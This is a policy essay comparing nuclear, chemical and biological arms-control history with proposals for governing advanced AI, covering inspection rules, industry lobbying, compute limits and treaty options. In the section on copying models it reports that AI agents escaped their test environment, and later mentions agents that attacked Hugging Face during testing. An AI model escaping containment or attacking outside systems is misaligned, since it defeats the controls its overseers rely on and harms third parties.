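In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas from rock. In July 1962 the American programme, Plowshare, set off a 104-kiloton device under the Nevada desert, making a crater about 100 metres deep and 390 metres wide. A device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so the NPT's negotiators did not try to distinguish peaceful devices from weapons, and Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire any nuclear explosive. In return, Article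 V promised those states the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear-weapon states would carry out for them cheaply.

India thought this arrangement discriminatory and stayed out of the treaty. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India maintained that its promises to the two countries did not rule out a peaceful explosion. Canada, which had warned in 1971 that it would treat any explosion as a breach, stopped nuclear cooperation with India. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, admitted in 1997 that the device was a bomb.

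Governments then tightened the rules on peaceful nuclear explosions. From 1978 the main exporters of nuclear technology required buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives of any kind. In 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of the 1996 test-ban treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. No country ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V.

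So governments can draw a line where the technology doesn't provide one. Here they banned a device regardless of what its owner meant to do with it, much as a cap on compute would apply to every large training run. But they gave up little by banning peaceful explosions. Plowshare's gas wells produced slightly radioactive gas that nobody wanted to buy, and excavation spread fallout. Governments would give up much more by banning the most capable AI, because the ban would also stop uses that people want. Röhrlich's argument therefore supports the view that governments can draw such a line, but it does not show that they would accept a ban on the most capable AI.

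### The price of abstaining

According to AI Frontiers, even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, so a state either has that advantage or lacks it. AI instead becomes more useful gradually, as its performance improves. Superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting lead, but Horowitz and Kahn consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven idea.

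Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, defend the comparison by pointing out that the IAEA also deals with medicine, farming and law enforcement. This shows that nuclear technology has more uses than critics of the comparison acknowledge, but hospitals and farms still depend far more on computing than on radioactive isotopes.

If AI's value rises by degrees, as the critics themselves say, a country that stops slightly short of the best possible model loses only a little, so some limits may be tolerable. AI Frontiers also suggests that free models a short way behind the leaders may be good enough for most business uses and for many military and criminal ones. If so, a cap on the leading models would not deprive most companies of much, but it would also be less useful because it would not protect anyone from the free models.

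The history of electricity is also relevant to what a pause would cost businesses. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that technologies with broad uses take years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb them often matters more than its ability to invent them. If AI follows this pattern, businesses would spend the first years of a pause learning to use the models they already had.

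AI may spread faster than electricity did because it needs no new wiring. Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months. A pause in AI development would affect developers long before the rest of the economy, because they have borrowed and spent heavily, expecting to sell better models.

What a government will give up also depends on what others offer or threaten. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early nuclear weapons programmes when the United States offered them protection and access to its market, and threatened to end military support, according to a September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs that Minval published in Russian. The United States had this leverage because both relied on it for their defence. The United States and China have no such protector, so what a country loses by abstaining is a more serious obstacle to a cap on these two leaders than to an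 agreement among countries that want access to their chips and models.

### How nuclear companies shaped inspection

By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026) objects more to these companies' freedom from public accountability than to their number. The American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, is elected and can be impeached by Congress, while the head of an AI company who decides to release a dangerous model answers to investors.

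In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, draws the opposite conclusion from the critics, that private ownership is a reason to control AI as strictly as nuclear technology. The early history of nuclear technology partly supports him. DuPont and Union Carbide ran plants for the Manhattan Project, and only an act of Congress kept American companies from owning bomb material from 1946 to 1964. But the government had paid for those plants and already owned them. To put AI under the same kind of ownership, it would have to take over businesses that private investors have built.

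It could also leave them in private hands and inspect them. Backovsky and Bryson note that the IAEA already audits private installations as well as public ones. Those inspections take their current form partly because companies objected to an earlier version.

In 1967 West German manufacturers of reactors and nuclear fuel feared that inspectors would pass their secrets to competitors. They also complained that their American and British rivals would escape inspection, because the NPT would require it only of states without the bomb. In December President Johnson offered to open America's civil nuclear plants to IAEA inspection, and Britain made a similar offer. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, and the offers were meant to spread the commercial burden of inspection more evenly.

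Engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre, led by Wolf Häfele, worked on the problem of secrecy. They proposed that inspectors should follow nuclear material through a plant by measuring it at a few strategic points, with instruments where possible, instead of walking through the whole building. The NPT's preamble endorses this principle. When IAEA members wrote the standard inspection agreement in 1970 and 1971, West Germany and Japan got them to include protection for commercial secrets and a limit on the number of inspections. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the usual annual maximum is:

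Days of inspection = 30 × √E

A day means one inspector's working day. E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in units equivalent to one kilogram of plutonium. A plant that handles 2,500 kg of plutonium a year can therefore receive up to 1,500 days of inspection. One that handles 10,000 kg can receive up to 3,000, so the limit only doubles when the amount of plutonium quadruples.

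Japanese companies wanted terms as good as Euratom's. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after the IAEA had agreed to such terms.

The concessions made inspections acceptable to two countries that could have built a bomb, but they also made inspections weaker. Routine inspectors could go only to the agreed points, which later helped Iraq hide its work at Tuwaitha. AI companies would probably ask for similar limits, and they would have a better reason, because they would risk losing a model's weights.

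### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention reached much further into private business than the NPT, since thousands of ordinary factories handle chemicals that can also be used in weapons. During the 1980s, reports that Western companies had sold Iraq ingredients for poison gas embarrassed the industry. The American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, decided that a treaty was likely and chose to help write the rules rather than fight them. Companies let officials practise inspections at working plants, and at a conference in Canberra in September 1989, industry representatives from many countries backed a ban.

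The Chemical Weapons Convention includes terms that are useful to chemical companies. Inspectors concentrate on plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. In 1997 the Chemical Manufacturers Association told the US Senate that staying out could cost American companies $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention that April by 74 votes to 26.

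American drug companies took the other side a few years later, when governments were negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. They opposed routine visits to their laboratories, where a microbe sample might reveal years of secret research. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft, partly to protect commercial secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors. Industry can make a treaty easier or harder to pass, depending partly on what secrets inspections might expose.

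AI companies resemble the drug companies in this respect but differ from both industries in another. Chemical companies had to prove that they were not making poison gas, which few of them wanted to make, whereas a cap on AI would restrict the product that leading AI developers exist to sell. A closer precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the gases that destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, their largest producer, had long resisted limits but came to support them, and in 1988 it promised to stop making the gases altogether, expecting to sell substitutes. A developer told to stop at a certain level of capability has no obvious substitute to sell, although it could keep selling and refining its existing models.

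AI is easier to regulate than chemicals in one respect, the number of companies involved. Belfield argues that regulating the largest training runs means dealing with only 5 to 10 very big companies. A government can negotiate with each of them, and all can afford a compliance department.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

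An outside auditor could be a useful start, since companies used to outsiders may object less to inspectors later. The accord also includes Nvidia, which designs the chips that the other signatories use. But the accord would give little help to a foreign government that wanted evidence about American AI. It is an agreement between an American president and American companies, and a company can leave it without breaking any law.

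The Chemical Weapons Convention restrains private companies through its member states. Each state must make the convention's prohibitions part of its own criminal law and must answer to the other members if a company on its territory breaks them. Klyman and Piliero find a similar idea in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. They would extend that responsibility to catastrophic AI systems. A government that had to answer for the damage its companies' AI did abroad would have a reason to regulate those companies, even if it cared little about the danger at home.

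An article in War on the Rocks argues that oversight should bind every company, because policy should not depend on their goodwill. If one company keeps a voluntary promise to hold back a model and a competitor releases its own, the first company loses customers and the public is no safer.

### What can be copied

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that governments could control nuclear weapons because the weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and leave traces that inspectors can measure. They write that AI is essentially software, and that open-source models make it even harder to contain.

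Knowledge of how to build a bomb was never easy to contain either. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that experts judged credible. Such designers still lacked the fissile material to build one. If access to computing power limits AI developers in the same way, copying matters less than the critics think.

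Writing in AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese chipmakers to catch up eventually. They think export controls delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it.

Belfield replies that training at the frontier is physical, scarce and costly. He wrote in 2024 that the largest run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times the compute that went into GPT-4. At the earlier rate of 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per H100 in 100 days, the run would need roughly 59 million chips:

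2 × 10²⁹ / 3.4 × 10²¹ ≈ 5.9 × 10⁷

Belfield puts the power needed at 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses. But 59 million H100s, at 700 watts each, would draw about 41 gigawatts, so his figure requires much more efficient chips or a longer run. Either way, a small group could not build such a project in secret. Even Klyman and Piliero, who reject the nuclear analogy, concede that governments can control compute.

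Belfield and his critics can both be right, because he is mostly describing how a developer makes a new leading model, while they are mostly describing what happens once a model exists. At that point, the model is more like a finished bomb than a bomb design, though unlike a bomb it is easy to copy.

The critics also sometimes confuse wide use of a model with wide copying of it. Companies want many customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic serve theirs over the internet without releasing the weights of their leading models. A rule requiring developers to guard those weights would be compatible with that business, but not with that of a company that publishes its weights.

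Guarding a model may still be harder than guarding a warhead. According to the Modern War Institute article, nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through orders, locks and treaties, but the makers of an advanced AI must also control a system that might outwit them. Unlike a warhead, which cannot leave its silo by itself, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July. A government might therefore sign a treaty in good faith and break it by accident. That risk is a reason to share safety methods with a rival. Klyman and Piliero cite the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were locked.

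### Acting before a disaster

Afina and Lewis write that fear of nuclear war was well founded after 1945 and was a main reason for the NPT, but that in 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The Foreign Affairs essay, written after the incidents of 2026, takes the risk more seriously. It still doubts that those incidents will have much effect on the public, because they did no large-scale harm and were remote from most people's lives. It adds that waiting for an AI disaster would be too dangerous.

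Röhrlich argues that the shock of Hiroshima alone does not explain why leaders tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the spread. The first international plan for control failed in 1946, governments took another 11 years to set up the IAEA, and the NPT opened for signature 23 years after the bombing. Röhrlich adds that Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to make nuclear technology respectable and to draw attention away from its military side. Hiroshima evidently was not enough to produce a treaty, though it may have been necessary.

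Smaller events and scientific forecasts have also moved governments. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The radio operator died that September. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and worry about fallout in milk and children's teeth helped bring about the test ban of 1963. In 1983 scientists including Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests across the world. Nobody had ever seen such a nuclear winter, but Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing of it had been a great spur to him and his colleagues. He was looking back after more than a decade, however, and had other reasons to want fewer weapons.

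*Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, compares AI to nuclear winter. It warns that treating AI like the sudden blast of a nuclear attack would revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. If AI does its damage slowly or in many places at once, there may be no single event that alarms every government.

Even the arrival of superintelligence might be hard to recognise. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in August 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still would not believe it without more proof. According to the Modern War Institute article, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, so governments may argue for some time about whether anyone has built it.

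### Which treaties the objections defeat

The table shows how the five objections apply to AI treaties modeled on the NPT and the INF Treaty, and to the more modest idea that rivals should notify one another of large training runs.

| Objection | Copy of the NPT | Copy of the INF Treaty | Notice of large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and military uses look alike | Serious: inspectors could not confirm that a permitted model had only peaceful uses | Minor: the ban would cover every use | Minor: the rule would cover every large run |
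| Abstaining costs too much | Serious for the states that must abstain | Serious for both leaders | Minor: nobody has to abstain |
| Companies build it | Each state would need a law | Each state would need a law | Each state would need a law |
| Software copies freely | Serious for finished models, less so for chips | Serious: nobody could confirm that every copy was gone | Minor: notice comes before the model exists |
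| There has been no Hiroshima | Less pressure to sign | Least pressure for the costliest promise | Governments may sign without much pressure |

AI treaties copied from the NPT and the INF Treaty do badly, and the objections to them reinforce each other. Notification withstands all five objections, but only as long as training a leading model takes a great many chips. If better algorithms let a developer train one with a few hundred, the last physical sign of a forbidden project would disappear, and neither notification nor a copy of either treaty would work.

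Critics of nuclear models usually propose alternatives. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* expects artificial general intelligence to follow the path of other information technologies, so it favours drawing on how governments have managed those. Klyman and Piliero prefer limits on behaviour to limits on the technology itself. They point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their warships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other, and to the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Neither agreement required counting or inspections, which made them quick to reach. The cyber pledge was also easy to break, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

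Afina and Lewis recommend the International Telecommunication Union, partly because it revises its radio rules at regular conferences. Both they and AI Frontiers also mention the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA is a stricter model than the IAEA, because it can keep a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, while the IAEA cannot stop a country from opening a reactor. But the FDA has this power only inside the United States. It also acts when a company wants to sell something, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

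Whatever model governments choose, they will need authority over their own companies. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the *War on the Rocks* podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Establishing domestic authority can take years even when the industry is willing, as it was with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, Congress passed the law applying it to companies in October 1998, and inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in 2000.
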